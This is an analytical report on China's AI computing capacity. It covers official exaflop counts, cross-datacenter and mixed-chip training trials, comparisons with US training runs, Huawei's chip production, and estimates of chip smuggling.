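At the end of June 2026, China had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing power, 177 percent more than a year earlier, according to MIIT. It also had more than 70 transmission corridors between major computing hubs and key regions, and officials had approved 17 regional nodes, which run the network's local marketplaces. Xinhua's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026) also reported that network performance between the hubs had improved by 10 percent, but did not specify whether this meant delay, bandwidth or something else.

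The figure of 2,185 exaflops assumes 16-bit numbers, as stated in a second report by Xinhua (2026). A chip's rated speed depends heavily on precision. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and far slower on ordinary 32-bit numbers. At 16 bits, 2,185 exaflops is the combined peak rate of about 2.2 million H100s.

Official counts differ even for the same month. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025) reported the ministry's figure for June 2025. The figure for the end of 2025 comes from the National Data Administration's annual report, as covered by Huanqiu. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported the higher count for June 2026, and Gao and Xiang (2026) reported the July count in *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*.

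| Date | Announced by | AI computing power (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | MIIT | 788 |
| December 2025 | National Data Administration | 1,590 |
| June 2026 | MIIT | 2,185 |
| June 2026 | National Institute of Data Development | 2,400 |
| July 2026 | National Data Administration | 2,450 |

The two counts for June 2026 differ by 10 percent, so they probably cover different sets of facilities. The 177 percent rise at least compares two figures from the same ministry.

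Older totals are even harder to compare. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), put the eight hubs at 215.5 exaflops in March 2025, including about 174 exaflops for AI. Three months later, the ministry counted 788 exaflops nationwide. The hubs hold most of China's AI capacity, so the lower figure was probably based on 32-bit numbers. The 300-exaflop target from 2023 may have been too, in which case China beat it by much less than it appears.

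All these figures seem to be sums of rated peak speeds, so an idle chip would count as much as a busy one. The announcements don't mention any deduction for age. If the totals include Nvidia's V100 from 2017, eight of them count as much as one H100, although few developers would choose V100s for a large model today.

The growth rate is also surprisingly high. At 350 trillion operations per second per chip, adding 1,397 exaflops in a year would take 4 million chips. The academy cites an estimate that buyers in China acquired over 2.7 million accelerators of all makes in 2024. Newer chips are faster and sales have probably grown, which may explain the difference. The ministry may also have counted more facilities than before, or used the doubled speeds that some makers quote for calculations that skip zeros.

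The ministry publishes an occupancy rate, which was 71.4 percent in June 2026. This is the share of racks with equipment in them, and it covers all computing facilities, not only those for AI. The rate can't show how much of the 2,185 exaflops is idle, because empty racks add nothing to that total and occupied racks may hold chips that nobody is using.

### Few, mixed and scattered

The Purple Mountain Laboratories white paper, which described the training test over 2,000 km, also contains a frank diagnosis of China's high-end AI computing. Zhou and colleagues call it "few, mixed and scattered", and give a cause for each:

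- **Few:** US restrictions have made Nvidia's advanced chips extremely scarce, and many different operators have divided up the supply.
- **Mixed:** Chinese chipmakers are pursuing several designs at once, and they keep bringing out new models as they try to keep up with Nvidia.
- **Scattered:** Local governments treat AI computing as public infrastructure, so their building projects have spread the chips over many cities.

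Only the first cause comes directly from the export rules. The second is partly an indirect effect, since the rules gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. By 2024, Chinese chips made up 30 percent of the market, twice their share a year earlier, according to the academy. In May 2026, nine types of Chinese AI chip passed a government security review, Bloomberg reported. A single site can also mix chips. China Mobile's pool of 1,024 chips in Shandong combines two generations from Iluvatar CoreX, 304 newer and 720 older.

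The scattering has more to do with domestic policy. The NDRC added AI computing centers to its list of "new infrastructure" in 2020, and local governments and their investment companies then built many of them. Even Lichuan, a county-level city in the mountains of Hubei, has one. Export controls made this a bigger problem, because chips that went to local projects left fewer for large clusters.

Official figures can make the chips look more concentrated than they are. Gao and Xiang reported that the hubs and the three newer zones hold over 85 percent of China's AI capacity, but a hub can be a region the size of a large country. Jiangsu, a province in the Yangtze delta, had 284 datacenters with a total of 65.51 exaflops of AI computing at the end of 2025, according to the provincial government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). That averages 0.23 exaflops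 per datacenter, or about 660 chips that each perform 350 trillion operations per second. Many of the datacenters probably have no AI chips, in which case the average for the rest is higher.

The National Data Administration counted 42 clusters with at least 10,000 chips at the end of 2025. If each cluster had exactly 10,000 chips and each chip performed 350 trillion operations per second, the 42 clusters would provide 147 exaflops, or 9 percent of the national total at the time. With twice as many chips, each twice as fast, they would provide 37 percent. Under either assumption, most of the capacity was in smaller clusters.

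### Owner, architecture and place

Zhou and colleagues describe three ways two sites can differ. The sites may have different owners, such as a company, a university and a city-run industrial park. They may differ in architecture, which includes the chips, internal network and management software. They may also be in different places, from two campuses in one city to opposite ends of the country. Training is simplest at a single site with one owner and one architecture, and hardest across sites that differ in all three ways.

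China Telecom's fiber trials addressed the distance between datacenters, and the mixed-chip systems addressed differences in chip architecture. In August 2025, Zhou and colleagues wrote that no earlier Chinese project had addressed the problem of machines having different owners, which they consider a greater obstacle than differences in technology. Owners worry about who controls their data, who may schedule work on their machines and whom they can trust.

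Separate ownership also causes address conflicts. Private networks often use the same ranges of internal addresses, so a server in one center may have the same address as a server in another. Neither owner notices until somebody connects the centers. The laboratory's solution wraps each packet in an outer packet that carries the number of the customer's virtual network. Gateways remove the outer packet at the other end, and neither center has to renumber its machines.

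Computing centers also rank their users differently. One center may use levels from "VIP 0" to "VIP 3", while another distinguishes administrators, managers and normal users. A shared scheduler needs a table that translates each local rank into a common one, and the centers' owners have to agree on the translation.

The centers' owners also have to agree on the scheduler's goal. Suppose three centers have six free servers each. One waiting job needs all 18, and two smaller jobs need 10 and 4. Running the large job first keeps every server busy, while running the small ones first serves two customers sooner but leaves four servers idle. Zhou and colleagues use a similar example to show that the best order depends on whether the goal is high utilization, many finished jobs or meeting a deadline. A single owner can choose one of these goals, but three owners with different customers may each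 prefer a different one.

### Evidence of idle capacity

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology found in November 2025 that the use of AI computing centers varied widely, with room for improvement especially at those built by local governments and state investment companies. The academy described a tendency to put construction ahead of operation, and urged governments to prevent low-quality duplicate projects. This is fairly strong criticism from a state research institute. The 2023 action plan had already called for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where fewer than half of the racks were occupied.

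Zhou and colleagues add a commercial reason. Before 2025, many companies rented whole clusters for years to train their own general-purpose models, an arrangement the white paper compares to real estate. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released strong models that anyone could use for free, many of these companies stopped training their own, which left the clusters they had rented without customers.

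The evidence doesn't establish a national figure for idle chips. The academy reports use of over 80 percent at local centers in Ningbo and Lichuan, but it presents these as success stories. The accounts of empty clusters date from 2025, and demand may have absorbed some of that capacity since then.

A busy cluster also runs well below its rated speed. In the academy's survey of the industry, 40 to 50 percent utilization during training counted as rather good. Even if every idle chip were used for training, more than half of the 2,185 exaflops would therefore still go unused.

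### Placing a job and splitting a job

A computing network can use scattered chips in two ways. It can send a whole job to whichever site has room, or split one job across several sites that work on it together. Officials often call both "scheduling", but the two have very different network requirements.

For the laboratory's 101-billion-parameter test model, placing a whole training job at a distant site would require much less data transfer than splitting it between sites. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 200 gigabytes. A customer placing the job sends the model to the site once and receives the finished version once. A company's own training text adds little, since 50 million tokens take up well under a gigabyte. In the laboratory's split run, about 4 gigabytes crossed the link in each direction every 64 seconds. Over three days, that comes to 16 terabytes each way,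 80 times as much as for the placed job. A placed job also keeps running if the long-distance link fails.

Placing jobs is what the national system is built to do. *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, the official construction plan for its nodes, describes one national node, plus regional nodes and others for particular industries. It works roughly as follows:

1. An owner registers its computing resources with a node and receives a unique identifier for them.
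2. The node connects to the owner's system through a standard interface, so that it knows what is available.
3. A customer submits a request.
4. The node searches for computing power and network connections that fit.
5. Other companies can resell the computing power, distribute tasks and make sure that they run.

None of these steps divides a training job or coordinates chips at different sites while they compute. Carriers can offer dedicated lines through the nodes, so a skilled customer could presumably rent two sites and a line between them. The customer would still have to do the difficult work of dividing the job and coordinating the chips, as the engineers did in the earlier trials.

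The national service platform is therefore a marketplace. In September 2026, China Daily reported that it had more than 10,000 business users, over 200 service providers and more than 2,000 computing products. The National Data Administration also operates a platform for monitoring and scheduling. By the end of July, it monitored 1,450 exaflops, or 59 percent of the national total. Days earlier, *已有140万PFLOPS智能算力接入全国一体化算力网试验验证平台* (Wang, 2026) had described 1,400 exaflops as connected to a "trial and verification platform", probably the same one. The state can see what is in a cluster by monitoring it, but monitoring doesn't give the platform the power to assign work to the cluster.

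Local platforms are much smaller. In July 2025, Shanghai's platform had access to about 18 exaflops, including some in Xinjiang and Hunan, while the city itself had about 100. Wuxi's platform combined 20 centers with a total of 3.6 exaflops and had served 17 companies. The Chongqing municipal government's draft plan, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案（2025—2027年）*, would connect the city's platform to those of five other provinces by 2027. The national platform is meant to cover all 31 provincial-level regions and will depend on many such links.

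According to Zhou and colleagues, most of these platforms in 2025 published prices and matched buyers with sellers but could not schedule anything. In their view, no system in the world could automatically spread the training of one model over sites with different owners, chips and locations. Their own scheduler did this in a test on a few servers, and CENI, the research network behind the 98 percent claim, could reserve the bandwidth. China Telecom's Xirang platform has restarted and coordinated a split job, but only between the company's own sites.

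Other carriers have split jobs in similar trials. China Unicom trained a model over 300 km from its center in Lingang, Shanghai, and reported more than 95 percent of the efficiency of a single cluster. The bandwidth ratio was above 16:1, less demanding than China Telecom's 32:1. China Mobile reported over 98 percent for a 70-billion-parameter model at a center in Hebei, using 800-gigabit Ethernet links. The academy describes both trials but does not give the number of chips. Each carrier appears to have used its own sites and connections, so neither trial tested the national network as a service for outside customers.

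### Which developers would use pooled chips

According to Zhou and colleagues, companies that pretrain large models (train them from scratch on general text) have little interest in such a service. They can keep a cluster busy for years with a single model, and often understand the hardware better than the company renting it to them. If they have to use several sites, they prefer at most three, close together, with identical chips and the same owner, and connected by dedicated fiber. If possible, they would rather have the servers moved into one building.

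Other evidence mostly supports this. China Telecom and Meituan appear to have trained their largest models at single sites. In *中国移动云智算新一代网络基础设施白皮书* (2025), China Mobile's engineers plan to concentrate training in clusters of up to a million chips and spread only the running of finished models over many locations. Shanghai AI Laboratory's nine-cluster run is the main exception, but a company under pressure to release a model might not accept the complications of training that way.

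Zhou and colleagues see a better market in post-training, the further training of a finished model, which includes the small company jobs their test was meant for. Customers for this work don't need the fastest hardware and care mainly about price and waiting time. But many are reluctant to use a public cloud because they don't want their data to leave the company, find the data slow to transfer or distrust the provider. A national marketplace would have to overcome the same objections.

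Small jobs also have the least need for splitting. Even a center with 0.1 exaflops has almost 300 chips, each running at 350 trillion operations per second, enough for about ten jobs of 24 to 30 chips. If much of the country's capacity is idle, a scheduler should usually find one site with room for the whole job. If no site has room, there is less idle capacity to pool. Splitting would help in the intermediate case, where every suitable center has a few free servers but none has enough. The laboratory created this situation for its test.

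The academy estimates that about 90 percent of training jobs are fine-tuning for models that small centers can handle. But pretraining takes 90 to 99 percent of the computing needed to train a large model, and the academy recommends clusters of 10,000 high-end chips for it. A network that places small jobs well could therefore serve most customers. It would do little directly for the largest training runs, but it could free capacity for them by moving small jobs out of the large clusters.

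## How the cases compare

Several Chinese developers report that the distance between datacenters reduces their training speed by less than a tenth, but they did not all measure the loss the same way. The table lists the main cases, along with a test that Nvidia ran in the United States.

| Developer | Chips | Sites and distance | How the work was split | Length of run | Relative efficiency and baseline | Evidence |
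|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom | 1,024 GPUs, make unknown | 2 sites, 120 km | Data or pipeline parallelism | Unknown | Over 95%, against one site | Announcement, engineers' papers |
| China Telecom | 1,024 GPUs, make unknown | 2 sites, 500 km | Several ways of exchanging data | Unknown | 97–99%, against one site | Announcement |
| China Unicom | Unknown | 300 km | Unknown | Unknown | Over 95%, against one cluster | State institute's report |
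| Purple Mountain Laboratories | 24 Nvidia H20s | 2 sites, over 2,000 km | Pipeline parallelism | Unknown | 89–98%, against one site | White paper |
| CENI research network | Unknown | Over 2,000 km | Unknown | Unknown | 98%, against one datacenter | Announcement |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Up to 10,112, makes unknown | Up to 9 clusters, distances unknown | Two-level training | 33 days | About 94%, from time spent on exchanges | Conference paper |
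| Shanghai AI Laboratory (DeepLink) | Unknown | Shanghai and Jinan, "over 1,500 kilometers" | Unknown | Unknown | None | Announcement |
| China Mobile (DiLoCoX) | 160 Nvidia A800s | Artificially slow links | Two-level training with compression | 4,000 steps | About 12%, against an estimate for one cluster | Paper |
| Nvidia | 3,072 Nvidia GPUs | 2 sites, about 1,000 km | Data parallelism, apparently | Unknown | Over 96%, against one site | Company blog post |
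| Infinigence-AI and partners (HETHUB) | 640 of type "A", 128 AMD | Apparently one site | Pipeline between chip types | Unknown | Up to 92%, against separate clusters | Paper |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (H2) | 1,024 of four types | Apparently one site | Pipeline between chip types | Unknown | 77–104%, against separate clusters | Paper |
| China Telecom (TeleChat2-115B) | Up to 8,000 Ascends | One site | Not split | About 3.5 months, by estimate | None (34% utilization) | Technical report |
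| China Telecom (TeleChat3, largest) | 8,192 Ascends | Apparently one site | Not split | Unknown | None | Technical report |
| Meituan (LongCat-2.0) | Over 50,000, make unknown | Apparently one site | Not split | Over a month | None (utilization above 30%) | Model card, company statements |

These percentages can't be ranked because their baselines differ. Only some compare a split job with the same job at a single site.

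### How much work each system did

Counting the Nvidia H100s that would have done the same arithmetic in the same time gives a fairer comparison of scale. The next table assumes that each H100 sustains 400 trillion operations per second, about 40 percent of its peak. For TeleChat2, it also assumes, as before, that each Ascend chip peaks at 350 trillion operations per second.

| System | Chips | H100s needed for the same work |
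|---|---|---|
| Purple Mountain Laboratories, 2,000 km | 24 | 4 |
| DiLoCoX | 160 | 6 |
| HETHUB | 768 | 100 |
| H2 | 1,024 | 170 |
| Nine-cluster run | 9,200 on average | 1,200 |
| TeleChat2-115B | 6,144 | 1,800 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 50,000 | 7,000 to 10,000 |

Purple Mountain Laboratories got its 98 percent result on a system about as powerful as four H100s, half of a typical server. The LongCat-2.0 run is the only one here that did the work of several thousand H100s, and Meituan apparently trained the model at one site. China Telecom's fiber trials are missing from this comparison because the company published neither the type of chip nor the time per step.

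### Longer distances, fewer chips

Purple Mountain Laboratories trained across 2,000 km with 24 chips, and China Telecom trained across 500 km with 1,024. Shanghai AI Laboratory used about ten times as many chips as China Telecom, but its clusters exchanged parameters only every two hours, over unknown distances. No Chinese developer has documented a run that combined thousands of chips, a long distance and an exchange at every step.

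Average traffic between sites differed widely among the three cases. The 24 chips sent about 0.5 Gbit/s in each direction. In China Telecom's 500 km trial, exchanging gradients would have taken about 280 Gbit/s on average if each step lasted the 10 seconds assumed earlier. A cluster of 1,024 chips in the Shanghai run sent 200 gigabytes every two hours, or 0.2 Gbit/s, less than half the rate of the 24 chips.

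The Shanghai run therefore put little strain on the network. Li and colleagues found that the servers holding the shared parameters were idle more than 95 percent of the time, and they saw room for more clusters. As clusters are added, model quality might become a problem well before bandwidth does.

The pattern also reflects what each developer wanted and owned. Purple Mountain Laboratories was targeting small jobs, China Telecom had its own fiber, and the Shanghai laboratory had several clusters with only ordinary connections between them. With so few cases, the pattern is weak evidence about what is technically possible.

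### Nvidia's test over 1,000 km

Nvidia has shown that the missing combination can work, so high efficiency at a distance is not unique to China. The company trained its Nemotron-4 340B model on 3,072 GPUs, first in a Chicago datacenter and then with half in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The split run kept over 96 percent of the single-site throughput, and utilization fell from 51 to 49 percent.

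A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel between the sites and back. Light could travel along about 2,100 km of fiber and back in that time, although equipment probably caused some of the delay. The delay was thus about the same as in the 2,000 km test with H20s, but Nvidia used 128 times as many GPUs.

Like China Telecom, Nvidia adds up gradients within each site before sending anything over the long link. Its software also cuts the exchange into chunks and sends them while the GPUs are computing. Each site keeps a full set of the extra values the training method stores for every parameter, so these don't have to cross the link.

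This result is more informative than the carriers' percentages because it includes utilization figures. The single-site run reached 51 percent utilization, a demanding baseline, so slow software can't explain why distance mattered so little. But Nvidia sells both the GPUs and the network equipment, and it did not publish the link's bandwidth, the GPU model or any measure of the trained model's quality.

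The test was probably also short. Epoch AI estimates that the full training of Nemotron-4 340B took 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if the 3,072 GPUs were H100s, they would have needed about 140 days to do that much computation at 49 percent utilization.

### The size of the nine-cluster run

The peak rates of the Shanghai laboratory's nine clusters add up to 3,264 petaFLOP per second. An H100 reaches 0.989 petaFLOP per second, so the clusters had a capacity of about 3,300 H100-equivalents. This conversion uses only peak arithmetic rates and ignores memory and the links between chips, which can matter just as much.

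If all nine clusters had run at peak speed for the full 33 days, they would have performed 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 38 percent utilization, the lower end of Meta's range for Llama 3, the total would have been 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The run used about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 15 percent of the theoretical maximum. The layer sizes that Li and colleagues published add up to roughly 100 billion parameters, so an overstated model size can't explain the gap. An analyst who knew only the hardware and the dates, and assumed Meta's utilization, would have overestimated the run's compute by a factor of 2.5. Similar estimates for other Chinese clusters could be wrong by as much.

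### Chinese and American training totals

Where developers have published parameter and token counts, the table uses the same rule of six operations per parameter per token. For other models, it uses Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The figure for Grok 4, the largest known training run, comes from a separate Epoch AI summary.

| Model | Approximate FLOP | Compared with the nine-cluster run | Basis |
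|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat3, 105 billion parameters | 4 × 10²³ | 0.3 times | Parameters and tokens |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's nine-cluster run | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 1 | Parameters and tokens |
| TeleChat2-115B | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 5 times | Parameters and tokens |
| LongCat-2.0 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 7 times | Parameters and tokens |
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 8 times | Epoch AI, parameters and tokens |
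| ByteDance's Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 18 times | Epoch AI, parameters and tokens |
| Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 26 times | Epoch AI, benchmark scores |
| xAI's Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 330 times | Epoch AI, hardware and training time |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 360 times | Epoch AI |

At the pace of the 33-day run, the nine clusters would need almost 33 years to match the computing used to train Grok 4 and about eight months to match that used for LongCat-2.0. The table omits the largest TeleChat3 model because China Telecom has not published how many tokens the model was trained on.

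The estimate for GLM-4-Plus is much less reliable than the one for Doubao-pro. Epoch AI inferred it from the model's benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models whose training compute is known. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴. If it overestimated GLM-4-Plus by the same factor, Doubao-pro would be the largest Chinese run in the table.

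Epoch AI's list seems to end around mid-2025, so newer Chinese models may have used more training compute. One candidate is Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It uses 104 billion parameters per token, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Each trillion training tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Kimi K3's training compute would match LongCat-2.0's at 16 trillion tokens and Doubao-pro's at 40 trillion.

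The American figures are probably out of date as well. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in computing for frontier language models at fivefold a year. If growth has continued at that rate since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest run by December 2026 would be nearly ten times as large as Grok 4's, but developers rarely publish how much computing they use.

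The nine Shanghai clusters are also small next to the largest single sites. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's Horinger site has 7 percent of that, or about 105,000, which is still more than 30 times the capacity of all nine clusters combined.

### What developers leave out

Most of the split tests have no published length, which makes it hard to judge their reliability. Hardware caused 11 of the 41 cluster failures in the nine-cluster run, or about one per 28,000 chip-days (a chip-day is one chip running for one day). China Telecom's rate was one core hardware failure every four days on 6,144 chips, or about one per 25,000 chip-days. The two teams may have counted failures differently, but at either rate, a system of 1,024 chips would have a hardware failure about once a month, so a fiber trial lasting a few days could easily have had none.

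Developers also often don't say who made their chips, so it is hard to tell whether a result depended on imported hardware.

Such gaps are common outside China too. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) examined about 4,000 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. They found no sign of which chips were used to train more than 40 percent of them. Z.ai was the only leading developer they found whose training documents mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips.

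Their search may also overstate Nvidia's share, because they treated mentions of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, as strong evidence. A developer might mention CUDA only to explain how to run a finished model.

A list of the chips used to train a model doesn't always show whether they were mixed in a single run. Ríos and colleagues list both Huawei and Nvidia hardware for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan and cite reports that DeepSeek trained its V4 model on a similar mix. Neither example shows whether the two makes of chip were used together in the same training step or for separate parts of the training.

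Developers say even less about cost. If 1,024 chips lose 3 percent of their speed, the owner loses the work of about 31 chips. That expense may be small compared with the cost of a 3.2 Tbit/s link over 500 km. China Telecom could use its own fiber, but another company would have to rent such a link, and China Telecom has not published a price.

Developers also spend most of their computing money on work other than the final training run, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which includes estimates for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Learning to split a run would add to that other spending.

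### Why throughput can't settle the question

No developer has published a quality comparison between a large model trained across multiple sites and the same model trained on the same data at one site. The missing comparison matters mainly for two-level training.

The speed of learning then depends on two things:

effective speed = relative efficiency × (tokens the control needs / tokens the split run needs)

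Suppose a two-level run keeps 94 percent of single-site throughput but needs 10 percent more tokens to reach the same loss. Its effective speed is then 0.94 / 1.10, or 85 percent of the single-site run's. If it needs 50 percent more tokens, its effective speed is 63 percent. If it never reaches the same loss, higher throughput can't make up for it.

Benchmark scores don't show this token penalty. The Shanghai model outscored Llama 3.1 70B even though the 33-day run used less than a quarter of Llama's 6.3 × 10²⁴ training FLOP. Better data could explain some of this. So could earlier training at a single site, which would put the Shanghai model's total above 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

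A full control would have required the same amount of computing again, at a single site. A smaller test would be to continue training one saved copy of the model both ways on the same data. Even with a tenth of the tokens, the single-site half would occupy one of the 1,024-chip clusters for about a month at the run's average speed per chip. Without such a test, the loss of quality at 100 billion parameters is unknown.

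## Whether chip restrictions can cap the scale of training

The amount of computing in the largest possible training run is the product of five quantities:

largest run = total capacity × share × utilization × relative efficiency × time

Total capacity is the combined peak rate of all chips in the country, and share is the fraction of that capacity a single training run gets. Export restrictions mostly reduce total capacity. Cross-datacenter and mixed-chip training can raise the share, with some loss of relative efficiency, but they do not increase total capacity.

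The nine clusters in Shanghai AI Laboratory's run had a combined peak of 3.3 exaflops, about 0.15 percent of China's official total of 2,185 exaflops for June 2026. The comparison is rough because the official figure dates from after the run and includes old and idle chips. If the true total were half as large, the share would still be about 0.3 percent.

The table shows how much training larger shares would allow in 100 days. It assumes 35 percent utilization, about what China Telecom reached with TeleChat2, and 94 percent relative efficiency, as in the nine-cluster run.

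| Share of official capacity | Exaflops | Largest run (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% (the nine clusters) | 3.3 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 0.02 times |
| 1% | 22 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 0.1 times |
| 5% | 109 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 0.6 times |
| 10% | 219 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 times |
| 100% | 2,185 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 12 times |

By these figures, China has enough chips to match the scale of Grok 4's training. A developer would need about 8 percent of the national total, and Huawei's Horinger site has about 5 percent. If American runs have kept growing at their earlier rate, as the last row assumes, a run using every AI chip in China would be only slightly larger than today's largest American run.

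Each developer's share of China's computing power is small partly because so many companies want some. Epoch AI calculated in July 2025 that Huawei's chips could in theory perform a combined 10²⁸ FLOP a year, but dozens of developers divided them up and used many of them to run finished models. Baidu's chief executive had already warned that China had too many language models. In the United States, xAI alone had roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, equal to over a third of the computing power probably in China at the time.

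### How much a split run can add

An owner with several sites can work out the gain from joining them:

gain = relative efficiency × capacity of all sites / capacity of the largest site

The largest of the nine Shanghai clusters had a peak of 479 petaFLOP per second, and all nine together had 3,264. At 94 percent relative efficiency, training on all nine would provide 6.4 times the computing power of the largest alone. At the same efficiency, China Telecom's six clusters of about 10,000 chips would give a factor of 5.6 if they were equally fast, and a developer that already has half of its capacity at one site could gain at most a factor of 1.9.

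The same calculation applies to runs that mix different kinds of chip. Suppose an owner has equal capacity in Nvidia and Chinese chips and reaches the 77 to 92 percent efficiency that H2 and HETHUB report for other mixtures. The mixed run would then be 1.5 to 1.8 times as large as a run on either kind alone.

An owner can make these gains only once. Frontier training runs are growing about fivefold a year, so a factor of 6.4 equals 14 months of growth. After that, the owner needs more chips to keep up.

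### Chips made in China

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips. In a 2026 report on the company's prospects, Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Those 1.5 million chips can do as much arithmetic as about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal 23 million H100s because each one is much faster. By this measure, Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the end of Epoch AI's range most favorable to Huawei.

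Memory is the main bottleneck. AI chips for training generally need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The table shows Epoch AI's estimate of how Huawei obtained memory for the year's chips.

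| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower type, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei designed the 950PR to process users' prompts. This part of running a finished model needs less memory bandwidth. Measured by rated speed, the 950PR accounts for about 380,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents. The other 500,000 or so have the fast memory that suits large training runs.

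Even this number may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet in late November. TrendForce relayed a report that CXMT, China's leading memory maker, had begun small-scale production of a recent generation of HBM and planned to expand it in 2027. Without the 240,000 chips that need Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would fall by about 120,000 H100-equivalents.

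Processors are easier to get. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes them for Huawei, would stop being the bottleneck. It conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 at 60,000 wafers a month, three times the most that Huawei's chips would need. However, Huawei has to share that capacity with other chip designers. Tom's Hardware reported that Cambricon, a rival, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026 and also depends on SMIC.

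Making more wafers also doesn't make each chip faster. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the process for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Earlier Ascend chips avoided part of this problem by using foreign-made processors. The Decoder reported that Huawei had got around the controls to stockpile over 2.9 million of them from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC.

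Other estimates of Huawei's output are lower. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, put the 2026 total at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s, according to Senate testimony by David Feith that the Hudson Institute published in June 2026. A B300 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so this is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figure is two to six times as high, but still small compared with Nvidia's output.

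Rising prices suggest that demand for Huawei's AI chips exceeds supply. According to TrendForce, the price of a 950PR card rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to over 80,000, and even the older 910C's price rose by more than a fifth. Huawei acknowledged in September that supply could not keep up (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output that year, if it has to rely on Chinese HBM. With very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could reach 12 to 18 million in 2030.

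### Chips bought, smuggled and rented

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every source of computing power. Most of its figures run to about the end of 2025. The table includes a separate smuggling estimate from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | ChinaTalk |
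| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggling | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Rental abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | ChinaTalk |
| All sources | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | ChinaTalk |

Without rentals, ChinaTalk's central estimates total 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. The National Data Administration counted 1,590 exaflops in December 2025, which equals 1.6 million H100s. The two figures are close, which makes the official total more believable, although they may cover different chips. ChinaTalk also worked backward from the computing that Chinese models and their users seemed to need, and again arrived at about 2.8 million, but with much more guesswork.

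**Smuggled chips.** Epoch AI added up the smuggled chips alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Half of these were in a US case against employees of the server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI then allowed for false allegations and assumed that roughly a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, which gave a median estimate of about 530,000.

The other method multiplied the number of sellers in the Chinese gray market by the number of chips each one handled, which gave about 700,000 chips. Neither method can narrow the range much, because nobody knows how many smugglers go undetected.

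Customs records also point to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

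**Licensed chips.** Legal sales of the H200 have added little so far. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales were $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 25, out of $107.6 billion in total data center revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). In the previous quarter, H200 sales to China were under 1 percent of $89 billion in revenue, according to ifeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 per chip, sales over the two quarters come to at most about 110,000 chips.

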